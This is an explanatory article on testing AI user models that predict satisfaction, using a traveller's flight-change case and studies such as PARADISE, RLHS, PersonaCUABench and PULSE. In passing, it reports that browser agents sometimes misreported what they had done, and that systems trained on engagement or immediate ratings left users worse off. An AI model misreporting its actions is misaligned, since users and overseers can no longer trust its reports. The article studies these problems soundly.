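# Validating predictions of human satisfaction before AI agents act on them

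## What a user model predicts and what an agent does with it

A user model is a system's internal estimate of what a person prefers, how satisfied they are, how much mental effort they can spare and what they would probably choose. AI agents are programs built on language models that can send messages, fill in forms and spend money. They increasingly act on such estimates without asking the person first. Validating a user model means comparing its estimates with what real people report and do, then checking whether the actions based on them are good.

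Suppose an assistant has access to the email, calendar and payment card of Marta, who is flying to a meeting on Thursday. On Tuesday at 2:10 pm, the airline writes that a schedule change leaves her 35 minutes to change planes. She can switch to a direct flight for a non-refundable $400 if she accepts by 3 pm, but she is giving a presentation until 3:30. The assistant can pay, let the offer lapse, or interrupt her presentation by alerting her phone. Marta took direct flights on two of her last three trips, and in March she wrote an angry email about a missed connection. Her calendar for Thursday also shows "Lunch, J.", which she would miss if she took the direct flight. From this information, the user model estimates a 90% probability that she would want the change.

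That number involves several different concepts. A preference is a comparison, such as Marta wanting this flight more than that one. Satisfaction is a judgement of how well something went, or would go, against what she wanted. She may prefer the direct flight and still be unhappy about the $400. Predicted satisfaction is the user model's estimate of that judgement, made without asking her. Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands of a person at a given time. It matters because answering an agent's questions also takes effort, and Marta has very little to spare at 2:10 on Tuesday. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for how agents treat their users, starts from the observation that an agent can complete a task correctly and still frustrate people, for instance by asking for confirmation too often.

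### From data to consequence

Errors can enter at every step between Marta's old emails and a $400 charge. The system collects data about her, builds a user model from the data, uses the model to make a prediction about this offer, and turns the prediction into an action, which then has consequences.

The data may reflect something other than Marta's taste, such as a travel policy if her employer chose and paid for the direct flights. The user model may be wrong even when the data is good. Perhaps the angry email was about lost luggage, or perhaps it was about the connection but she has since stopped minding. Even if the model is right in general, its prediction may be wrong in this case because nothing in the calendar shows how much J. matters. The rule that turns a 90% prediction into a purchase can also go wrong, even when the prediction is good, if it doesn't weigh the harm of a wrong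 purchase against the harm of missing the offer and of interrupting her. Finally, the purchase may have an unexpected effect, such as cancelling her return leg.

By the end of the chain, only a number and a charge are visible, so nobody looking at "90%" can tell whether it is based on Marta's tastes or her employer's. If Marta notices the charge on Wednesday, sighs and says nothing, her silence feeds back into the data, where it looks like approval.

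### Four statistical ideas

Testing a prediction means comparing it with what the real person reports or does, which is called the criterion. Reports and behaviour often disagree, so choosing the criterion takes some care. Most of the evidence about user models then rests on four ideas.

Correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises with another, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. PrefIx uses language models to judge how pleasant an interaction was, and Li and colleagues report correlations between 0.52 and 0.78 with human ratings, which is real but loose agreement. Correlation reflects how predictions are ordered, but not whether they are too high or too low. A model that predicts 4.5 for everyone who would say 3.5, and 3.5 for everyone who would say 2.5, has a perfect correlation of 1 even though every prediction is a full point too high. Its predictions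 are good enough for ranking two assistants, but not for deciding whether a particular person is happy enough to be left alone.

Testing on held-out people, whose data is used only for testing, guards against a model that has just learned the quirks of the people it was built from. Training on some of Marta's trips and testing on her others shows whether the model works for her on a new day. To learn whether it works for a stranger, testers need to leave all of Marta's trips out of training and then test on them.

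Comparing a user model with a simple baseline shows how much the model adds to a crude guess. Suppose 80 of 100 travellers would accept the airline's offer. Guessing "accept" for everyone is then right 80% of the time, without any knowledge of the individual travellers. A user model that is right for 83 of them improves on that guess by only three percentage points.

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out as predicted. Marta's trip alone cannot confirm or refute the 90%. Checking it requires collecting many cases in which the model gave about 90% and counting how many of those people wanted the change. Calibration is not enough by itself. The crude guess of 80% for all 100 travellers is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about which 20 would refuse. A model can also be calibrated over all its users but badly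 overconfident about some of them, or about expensive purchases, where errors do more harm.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

How much such errors matter depends more on the setting than on the model. If a music app picks the wrong next song, the listener can skip it in a few seconds. A setting may be high-stakes if even one of these conditions holds: the harm from a mistake is large, nobody can reverse it, it falls much more heavily on some people than on others, or the person affected cannot object in time.

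Marta's case has some of each. The sum is modest for some people and a week's food for others, the fare is non-refundable, and she will learn of the purchase only after the deadline for refusing it. A model built mostly from the data of business travellers with expense accounts will probably err most often about people who pay for themselves, and they would bear the harm. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never agreed to any of this, such as J., who has booked a table. The most extreme case is the unconscious patient, who cannot object at all and for whom others must choose a treatment.

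### From dialogue scores to models of a whole person

The idea of predicting satisfaction instead of asking for it is older than language models. *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), proposed a way to evaluate spoken dialogue agents, such as telephone systems that give out train times. One agent confirms every detail explicitly and makes few mistakes, while another includes its confirmations in the next question and finishes in about half the time. To compare such agents, *PARADISE* used users' satisfaction ratings to determine how much weight to give accuracy and speed.

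Users carry out set tasks with the agents and then fill in a survey. From each dialogue the evaluators compute task success, as a coefficient κ that corrects for agreement by chance, and a set of costs, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The performance of the agent is then

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

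where the $c_i$ are the costs and $\mathcal{N}$ puts every quantity on a common scale, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights α and $w_i$ come from linear regression: they are the values with which the measures best reproduce the users' ratings.

The paper illustrates this with invented data for sixteen users, eight for each of two train-timetable agents. Agent A does better at the task (a mean κ of 0.83 against 0.66), but agent B gets the higher mean satisfaction, 3.5 against 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repairs, and the two together account for 92% of the variation in the ratings. Agent B comes out ahead, though the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The 92% is not evidence that satisfaction is easy to predict, because the data are invented and the formula is tested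 on the same sixteen users it was fitted to. The example does show that people could reasonably rate the less accurate agent higher.

Walker and colleagues write that once the weights are known, satisfaction ratings "no longer need to be collected", because the formula can predict them from the dialogue. In the next paragraph, they urge caution about applying a formula to other agents or tasks. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes tests that justified this caution. Researchers used three working systems, for email, voice dialling and train timetables, fitting the formula on one system and applying it to another. The results were much better on the train system than on the voice-dialling one. The framework could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

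Later researchers trained statistical models on more detailed data. In one design that the *Survey on Evaluation Methods* covers, users rated the dialogue on a five-point scale after every turn. Ratings like these make it possible to estimate satisfaction during the conversation, early enough for the system to adjust. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), PARADISE by then served mostly as a reference point for newer techniques.

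With language models, developers moved from estimating how a conversation was going to modeling the person in it. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that only models the developer using it. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else wants or intends.) The second agent keeps three layers of memory: raw transcripts of past sessions, an analysis of each session's intent, emotional state and coding preferences, and an overall profile that combines these analyses. When an instruction is vague, the coding agent queries the second agent, gets back a suggestion such as keeping the edit minimal, and writes its code accordingly.

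On a benchmark of programming tasks with deliberately vague instructions, the share of tasks solved rose from 18.1% to 59.7% with the second agent. Satisfaction rose from 2.57 to 3.62 out of 5, but a language model playing the user gave those scores. The evidence from people is a three-week study in which 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions, in full or after changes, and turned down about one in seven. A developer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a second, but if the agent had acted on every suggestion, somebody would have had to find and undo the ones the developers rejected.

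A profile of this kind is also harder to test than a PARADISE formula. Each regression weight in the formula describes how one measure relates to satisfaction, and anyone with new ratings can check it. A written note that a developer likes minimal edits implies predictions about hundreds of future situations, most of which no test will ever cover.

### The agents of autumn 2026

Until recently most people met user models as recommendations they could ignore. That changed in September 2026, when Meta and OpenAI began to offer personal agents to the public. Meta launched Muse on September 8. It can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to Ortutay (2026), *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that learns from conversations and reflects on what matters to the person. OpenAI followed on September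 29 with agents called dots, which schedule meetings, arrange travel and help with budgets, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On December 2 the company opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's promotional post *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a user model when it says that dots "learn what matters to you" and look for ways to help before anyone asks.

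For now, a person must approve most of the actions through which a wrong prediction could do harm. MacRumors (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent of July 2025 was designed to seek permission before "actions of consequence". Dots still seek permission where money is involved. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announced a payment system for agents, promises a security check for every purchase, such as a face or fingerprint scan. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, writes that Muse draws up a plan and carries it out once the user authorises it, while a separate agent called Sentinel watches for actions the user has not approved.

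Users now approve each purchase, but *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting them to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" in time, within limits they set on spending, categories or periods. Such limits usefully cap the loss from a wrong prediction, but they don't make the prediction more accurate. An agent with a $500 travel budget can still buy the wrong $400 flight. While Marta approves every purchase, she can reject that flight after a glance at her phone, but under a standing permission she would lose the fare.

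The approval stage could supply some of the missing evidence. Each approval in the Wallet leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains, and if the company also kept the refusals it could compare the agent's proposals with people's decisions. The comparison would be partial, because it would leave out everything the agent never proposed, and because a tired person taps "approve" rather easily. (Marta's assistant might not get even that far with some airlines. United said in November that it will block agents from booking tickets.)

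Before the assistant may pay for Marta's flight on its own, somebody should be able to answer three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. Do people like Marta, and Marta herself, want the change about as often as the model predicts? Do the predictions lead to good decisions, given that a wrong purchase, a missed offer and an unneeded notification harm her to very different degrees? And do the predictions stay accurate once the assistant acts on them? Any test of the model will have used choices Marta made for herself, and after the assistant has booked every trip for a year, there may be few such choices left to compare the predictions with.

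## Choosing what counts as the person's satisfaction

Suppose Marta's assistant buys the direct flight at 2:12. At 3:31 she comes out of her presentation, reads that she no longer has to change planes and taps a thumbs-up. That evening she opens the new itinerary, realises she will miss lunch with J. and rates the purchase two out of five. She keeps the ticket because the airline won't refund it. A month later, she tells a colleague she wishes the assistant had asked.

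Marta's thumbs-up and the ticket she kept count in favour of the user model's 90% prediction, while her evening rating and her remark to her colleague count against it. Testers can't score the prediction until they decide which of these is the criterion. They need to decide before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever one makes the model look best. The main candidates are the four in Marta's story: a rating straight after the action, a rating after the person has checked the result, behaviour such as keeping or undoing the result, and endorsement on later reflection.

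### Moments, memories and choices

The choice of definition matters because the candidates often disagree. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) explains why. Economists usually infer the utility of an outcome from people's choices. The paper calls this decision utility and distinguishes it from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or painful the outcome actually is. In its example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is as likely to use one toaster as the other. Anyone who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

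Experienced utility can also mean either instant utility, which a person reports from moment to moment, or remembered utility, which is their judgement of the whole episode afterwards. In an early study at a Toronto hospital, patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds during a colonoscopy and later rated the procedure as a whole. The average of their discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments correlated at 0.67 with the overall rating. The length of the procedure, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes, correlated with the rating at only 0.03.

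This pattern, the peak-end rule, implies that adding mild discomfort to the end of a painful procedure should improve people's memory of it. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes than the other patients (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10), and afterwards they rated the total discomfort lower (4.4 against 4.9).

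Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the longer ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical history and findings. However, patients who remembered the colonoscopy as worse were less likely to return. Of those who ranked it as the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients had reported during the procedure did not predict who would return.

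A tester who wants to predict whether people will use an agent again should ask them afterward how satisfied they remember being. To find out how much trouble the agent causes them, the tester should ask during the session. An agent that learns to raise remembered satisfaction might add a charming message at the end of a tedious half-hour session without making the rest of it any less tedious.

### Ratings before and after the person checks

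A rating given straight after the action measures how the interaction felt, such as whether the agent was clear and quick and didn't ask too many questions. It is easy to collect, and the person has had no time to misremember the interaction. It is usually the best criterion for predictions about tone or interruptions. It works badly when the person doesn't yet know how things turned out, because they are then rating the outcome they expect, and most of their information comes from the agent.

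Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes in *RLHS*. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings a language model gave at the end of the chat, and another on ratings it gave after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random. Each person had to find a product that met a set requirement, such as 8K resolution, by asking the chatbot about the products' features. They rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

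| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight after | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-chat ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The chatbots are about equally good by the first rating but more than a point apart on a five-point scale by the second. The researchers set the requirements that participants shopped for, so 64% is not an estimate of how often people regret ordinary purchases.

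*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for agents that operate a web browser. Nine agents carried out 74 tasks for 44 invented people, or personas. Each persona rated its satisfaction when the agent delivered its final reply and, if the task was an action such as making a booking, again after seeing what had changed on the website. For failed actions, mean satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5. At delivery, the personas believed that 56% of the failed actions had succeeded, and they still believed this about 27% after checking. One reason for these mistaken beliefs is that agents sometimes misreported what they had done.

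All of these ratings came from a language model playing the personas, not from real users. The only comparison with people used two annotators, who rated the agents' work on 22 of the tasks. At delivery, each annotator gave the same score as the persona in about 37% of cases and came within one point in just under 80%. Agreement was somewhat lower after the check. The fall from 3.55 to 2.39 is therefore evidence about simulated raters, though Liang and colleagues' result with people was in the same direction.

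The later rating can be the worse one. In 138 runs, the persona had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the agent correctly stopped before the final step. Satisfaction with these stops fell from 3.69 to 1.86 after the check. The language model playing the persona still had the original instruction, which required the agent to finish the job, so it gave lower ratings to agents that had done what the persona asked. Testers can cause the same error with real people by showing them only that an offer was "not sent", without reminding them that they wanted to read it first.

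A rating given after the person checks the result works well for purchases, bookings and messages, where the result is visible within hours. The person has to see the result itself, such as the airline's booking confirmation. If they read only the agent's summary, they are still rating the agent's account of its work.

### What people do

Behaviour takes time, effort or money, which makes it harder to fake than a rating. It is also available for people who don't answer surveys, who are most users of deployed systems. If Marta spends 20 minutes on the phone cancelling a booking the agent made, she almost certainly didn't want it. Keeping the booking is much weaker evidence that she did want it, because she may not have noticed it, the cancellation deadline may have passed, or the fare may be non-refundable. Whether a person keeps or undoes what the agent did is a good measure of satisfaction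 when they know about the action and can reverse it easily and for free.

Developers often infer satisfaction from a broader kind of behaviour, engagement, meaning how much and how long people use a product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these developers to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real preferences.

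In the model, the user works through a stream of items, such as videos. Each is worth $\bar v$ to the thoughtful self while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user then goes on to the next one whether or not the thoughtful self has had enough. The expected number of items $T$ and the expected net benefit $S$ are

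$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as the benefit is positive. If it would be negative, the user stays away.

With $\bar v = 1.5$, $W = 1$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$, the user watches five items on average and gains 2.5. If the platform makes its content more interesting, so that $q$ rises to 5/6, the user watches six items and gains 3. If it instead makes the content more compulsive, so that $p$ rises to 0.5, the user also watches six items but gains only 1.5. A platform that measures only session length records the same improvement in both cases. If it keeps raising $p$, sessions get longer until $p$ passes about 0.71, when the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users better off. It can still make them worse off because it treats what people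 do as what they want.

A model like this shows what can happen but not how often it does. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement such as replies and retweets. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

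Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. A user model trained on engagement would therefore have scored the algorithm as a success, even though people said they liked its political choices less.

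Optimizing for what people say they want can also cause problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences, the feed became less angry and less partisan. Most of this change came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study re-ranked only about twenty tweets per person, so a real feed might turn out differently. Still, if developers choose stated preferences as the criterion, the agent will probably show people more of what they already agree with.

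### Endorsement on later reflection

Some actions take longer to judge than a purchase does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One example is an assistant that writes every message in someone's romantic life, word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Elsewhere in the data, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

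The analysis covered single conversations, so it cannot show how many people who gave a thumbs-up later changed their minds. Sharma and colleagues also note that the high ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to hand decisions over, in which case some users would still approve a year later. Researchers would have to ask the same users again to find out.

Later endorsement is the preferable criterion when an action affects relationships, health or a large sum of money. It is slow to collect, and many people will never answer. It is also subject to the peak-end rule and to luck. Marta may condemn a purchase that was sensible at 2:12 because a storm then delays the direct flight by six hours, or praise a reckless one because the airline cancels the connection she gave up. Testers can reduce this problem by asking separately how things turned out and whether the assistant should have gone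 ahead without asking, given what it could have known. They should also record the date, because people's wishes can change, as wishes about medical treatment sometimes do.

### Whether the question measures satisfaction

Once testers have chosen a kind of criterion, they still need to know how well their questions measure it, which psychologists call construct validity. For example, a person's rating of a flight change could reflect the flight, the app's pleasant design, or a habit of giving everything four stars.

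*Easy to Please* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2018) separated these influences in a study of 526 people choosing films to watch. Participants first said how excited they would be to watch each of ten randomly picked films and how much they expected to enjoy it. These answers measured how easily films in general satisfied them. They then picked five to seven films on a website that recommended films, and answered nearly identical questions about their picks. Finally, they rated the recommendations on understandability, effectiveness, control and trust.

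Those last four ratings were nearly identical, with correlations above 0.95 between every pair, so people seem to have answered all four questions from one overall feeling about the recommendations. That feeling correlated at 0.39 with satisfaction with the chosen films, partly because people who were easy to please rated everything higher. When the researchers instead measured how much more each person liked their own picks than the random films, the correlation fell to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

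The same effect can make a satisfaction predictor look more accurate than it is. If it learns only that Marta is hard to please and her colleague is easy to please, its predictions will correlate with their ratings even though it can't tell a good flight from a bad one. To detect this, testers can have each person rate some ordinary or randomly chosen actions, then check whether the model predicts how far that person's other ratings differ from this baseline. Testers need to collect these baseline ratings rather than rely on a person's past average, because participants' average ratings on the film website barely predicted how easily the random films pleased them. An important limitation of the study for this purpose is that participants rated the films before watching them, so it measured expected enjoyment.

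### The reliability ceiling

Even a well-chosen question gets noisy answers. On a five-point scale, Marta might give the same flight a four on Tuesday and a three on Friday without having changed her mind. Reliability, the share of the variation in reports that comes from real differences in satisfaction rather than random noise, limits how well any predictor can score.

The limit follows from a standard correction that Schaffer and colleagues use. If $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between two measures, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities, the correlation between the things they measure is

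$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Let $x$ be the prediction and $y$ the person's report. A perfect predictor has no noise of its own and matches true satisfaction exactly, so $r_{xx}$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ are both 1. The observed correlation is then

$$r_{xy} = \sqrt{r_{yy}}$$

If reports of satisfaction have a reliability of 0.70, even a perfect predictor of satisfaction correlates with them at only 0.84. A model that correlates at 0.60 with such reports has an estimated correlation of 0.72 with satisfaction itself. If the human ratings in PrefIx also had a reliability of 0.70, its judges' highest correlation, 0.78, would be close to the 0.84 limit.

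For an agent that will act next week, the relevant measure of reliability is test-retest reliability, which is how closely a person's answers agree with their own answers to the same questions later. Many studies, including the one on films, instead report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a person's answers to several similar questions agree in one sitting. A good mood on Tuesday raises all of Marta's answers that day, so alpha can be high even when her answers on Friday are quite different.

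Averaging repeated reports raises the ceiling on the correlation between predictions and reports. Two reports with a reliability of 0.70 each have a combined reliability of 0.82, which allows a correlation of up to 0.91. The formula assumes that errors in the reports are random and unrelated to the prediction. A model that has learned who gives generous ratings can exceed the ceiling because it predicts that bias as well as satisfaction. A correlation above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check the criterion before concluding that the model predicts satisfaction well.

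### Writing the criterion down

Testers can put these decisions on one page before they compare any prediction with any answer. For Marta's assistant, the steps might look like this:

1. Name the action and the authority at stake: accepting a paid flight change of up to $400 without asking.
2. Write the exact question and its scale. "Should the assistant have made this change without asking you?", with the answers yes and no, fits a model that outputs a probability.
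3. Fix when people answer and what they see first. They might answer that evening, after reading the airline's confirmation and their calendar for the day, and again two weeks after the trip.
4. Decide how to count the awkward cases, such as people who never answer, tickets they kept only because the fare was non-refundable, and changes that the assistant prepared but correctly left for them to approve.
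5. Plan the extra ratings. Each person rates a few ordinary actions as a baseline, and some of them answer the same question again a few days later, which gives the reliability and so the ceiling.
6. Say which answer prevails if the evening and the later one disagree. For a $400 purchase that nobody can reverse, the later one is the safer choice.
7. Date the page and publish it or lodge it with someone outside the team, much as Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

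## Testing a satisfaction predictor against real ratings

Once testers have written down the criterion, they can collect ratings and measure how closely a model predicts them. In a hypothetical trial, 400 travellers let assistants like Marta's handle their flight changes. Each traveller rates five changes from 1 to 5, for a total of 2,000 ratings. A user model predicts each rating from the traveller's emails, calendar and past trips.

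The ratings have to come from the travellers themselves, which isn't true of some published measures of satisfaction. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a language model scored how satisfied programmers were with an assistant's answers, and reviewers then checked the scores. The reviewers agreed in more than 87% of cases, but because nobody asked the programmers, this only shows that two outside readers of a conversation get similar impressions of it.

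### Splitting by person

Next, the testers put 300 travellers in a training group and the other 100 in a test group, so that every test prediction is for someone whose ratings weren't used in training. If they shuffled all 2,000 ratings and held out 20% of them, about four of Marta's five ratings would be in the training data. A flexible model could then use her home airport or phrasing to identify her and predict her usual score for the rest.

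After fitting the model on the training group, the testers compare it with two baselines. The first is the mean of all the training ratings, which is the obvious guess for someone who hasn't rated anything yet. The second is the person's own mean so far, once they have rated a few changes. This second baseline is often harder to beat, and comparing the model with it shows whether the model has learned only who rates generously.

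The results should include error, correlation and calibration. The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and rating, in points on the scale. The mean squared error averages the squares of those distances, so a few large misses can raise it a lot. If the model is calibrated, travellers give an average rating of about 4.5 to the changes for which it predicted about 4.5. The results should also state how many travellers never answered, because none of these measures includes them.

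### What PULSE could predict

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, followed much of this procedure on a large scale. Their method, PULSE, compares versions of an agent by how satisfied users are with them. They ran it on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and collected over 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Whenever the agent stopped work, a line in the chat asked the user to rate its performance from one to five stars. Nearly 1,000 people rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, with a mean of 4.07 stars.

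The predictor uses 15 features of each session. A language model labels the user's sentiment, the type of task and seven kinds of failure, such as misunderstanding the user's intention or adding functionality nobody requested. The other features are the number of messages the user sent and five actions in git, which programmers use to save and share versions of their code. For example, pushing code to a shared repository suggests that someone thought the work was worth keeping. Sentiment and pushes were the most informative features, though the correlation between pushes and ratings was only 0.12.

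Chen and colleagues fitted three statistical models to these features and compared them with three language models that read the whole session and predicted the rating. A random forest, which averaged the outputs of 400 decision trees, had the highest correlation with real ratings, 0.29, and a mean absolute error of 1.02 stars. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had a correlation of 0.24 and an error of 1.07. Among the language models, Claude 4 had the highest correlation, 0.23, with an error of 1.70, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest correlation, 0.14.

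The judges' errors are larger partly because they gave lower ratings than users did. OpenAI's o3, for example, rarely gave five stars. Adding a constant to a judge's scores would correct some of this without changing their order, and Claude 4 ordered sessions almost as well as logistic regression did. The reported squared errors are also hard to interpret. A mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error. For Claude 4 that square is 2.89, but the reported mean squared error is 2.04. The numbers would fit if the judges' column held the square root of the mean squared error.

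A correlation of 0.29 is a weak basis for action. Even after the best possible rescaling, such a predictor reduces squared error by only about 8% compared with guessing the overall mean, a baseline that the comparison leaves out. If predictions and ratings followed bell curves, the model would pick the more satisfied of two users about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this weakness, because ratings with a reliability of 0.70 would still allow a correlation as high as 0.84.

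The figure may also slightly overstate how well the models predict satisfaction. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the models on four fifths of the rated sessions, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating until every session had been predicted. They divided the sessions at random, so a user with several rated sessions could appear in both the fitting and test data. The resulting leak is probably small, because the 15 features are coarse and most raters contributed only one or two sessions. Dividing the data by person would have prevented it.

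### Using weak predictions to sharpen an average

Chen and colleagues did not build PULSE to judge individual users. They wanted to know which version of an agent people like better on average, and a weak predictor can help with that. The technique they used is prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of real ratings with a large number of predicted ones. For one version of the agent, with $n$ rated and $N$ unrated sessions, the estimated mean satisfaction is

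$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(\tilde X_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f(X_i)\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is a real rating, $f(X_i)$ is the prediction for that same session, and $f(\tilde X_j)$ is the prediction for an unrated session. The first term is the ordinary average of the ratings. The bracket measures how far the unrated sessions differ from the rated ones, according to the model.

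Suppose 150 rated sessions average 4.10 stars. The model's mean prediction is 4.00 for those sessions and 3.90 for 3,000 unrated ones. The rated sessions seem to have gone slightly better than the rest by chance, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls from 4.10 to 4.00. The predictor can be badly biased without biasing this estimate. If every prediction were one star higher, both mean predictions would rise by one star and the estimate would still be 4.00.

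The factor λ controls how much the predictions count. As *PPI++* (2023) explains, λ = 0 ignores them and gives the ordinary average, and choosing λ from the data keeps useless predictions from making the estimate worse. The variance of the estimate, which determines the width of its confidence interval, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{N}\right)$$

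The value of λ that makes this smallest, which *Regression for the Mean* (2024) also gives, is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2}$$

Putting it back into the formula, with $r$ for the correlation between ratings and predictions, gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

PULSE had about twenty unrated sessions for each rated one. With $r = 0.29$, the variance shrinks to 0.92 times its original value, and the confidence interval, which depends on the square root, becomes about 4% narrower. With 150 ratings, that is like collecting 13 more. This takes almost no extra effort because the unrated sessions are already on the server. But the model's errors about individual users cancel only in the average, so a decision about one user still relies on a prediction that is typically off by a whole star.

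### A narrowing that the theory does not allow

Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain. Across four comparisons between versions of the agent, the confidence intervals narrowed by 39.5% on average. By the formula above, a reduction that large would require a correlation of about 0.82. A predictor with a correlation of 0.29 could narrow the intervals by at most 4.3%, even with unlimited unrated sessions.

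An appendix to the paper lists the narrowing for all three statistical models. The expected values in this table come from the formula, with twenty unrated sessions per rated session.

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing | Reported narrowing, mean | Range over four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.5% | 19.0% | 1.0% to 50.9% |
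| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.1% | 39.5% | 5.5% to 65.0% |

The result for logistic regression roughly matches the theory. The other two models predict ratings only slightly better, yet the reported narrowing is many times larger. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between comparisons to how well the predictor explains the ratings in each test. To reach the 65% in the table, the predictor would need a correlation of about 0.96 with the ratings in that comparison.

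A likelier explanation is that the researchers fitted the model and corrected its predictions on the same ratings. A random forest can almost memorise its training data, while logistic regression with 15 features cannot. If the forest has memorised the rated sessions, its mean prediction for them is nearly the same as their mean rating, and with λ = 1 those two terms in the estimator nearly cancel. The estimate is then roughly the uncorrected mean prediction for the unrated sessions, and its interval is narrow because the model appears to make almost no errors. Chen and colleagues used a single predictor for all four comparisons, but they do not say whether its predictions for rated sessions came from models that had not seen those sessions. The pattern in the table suggests that the ratings were used twice but doesn't prove it. The comparison of memory settings, where the forest narrowed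 the interval by only 5.5%, fits this explanation less well, so the 39.5% remains an unexplained discrepancy.

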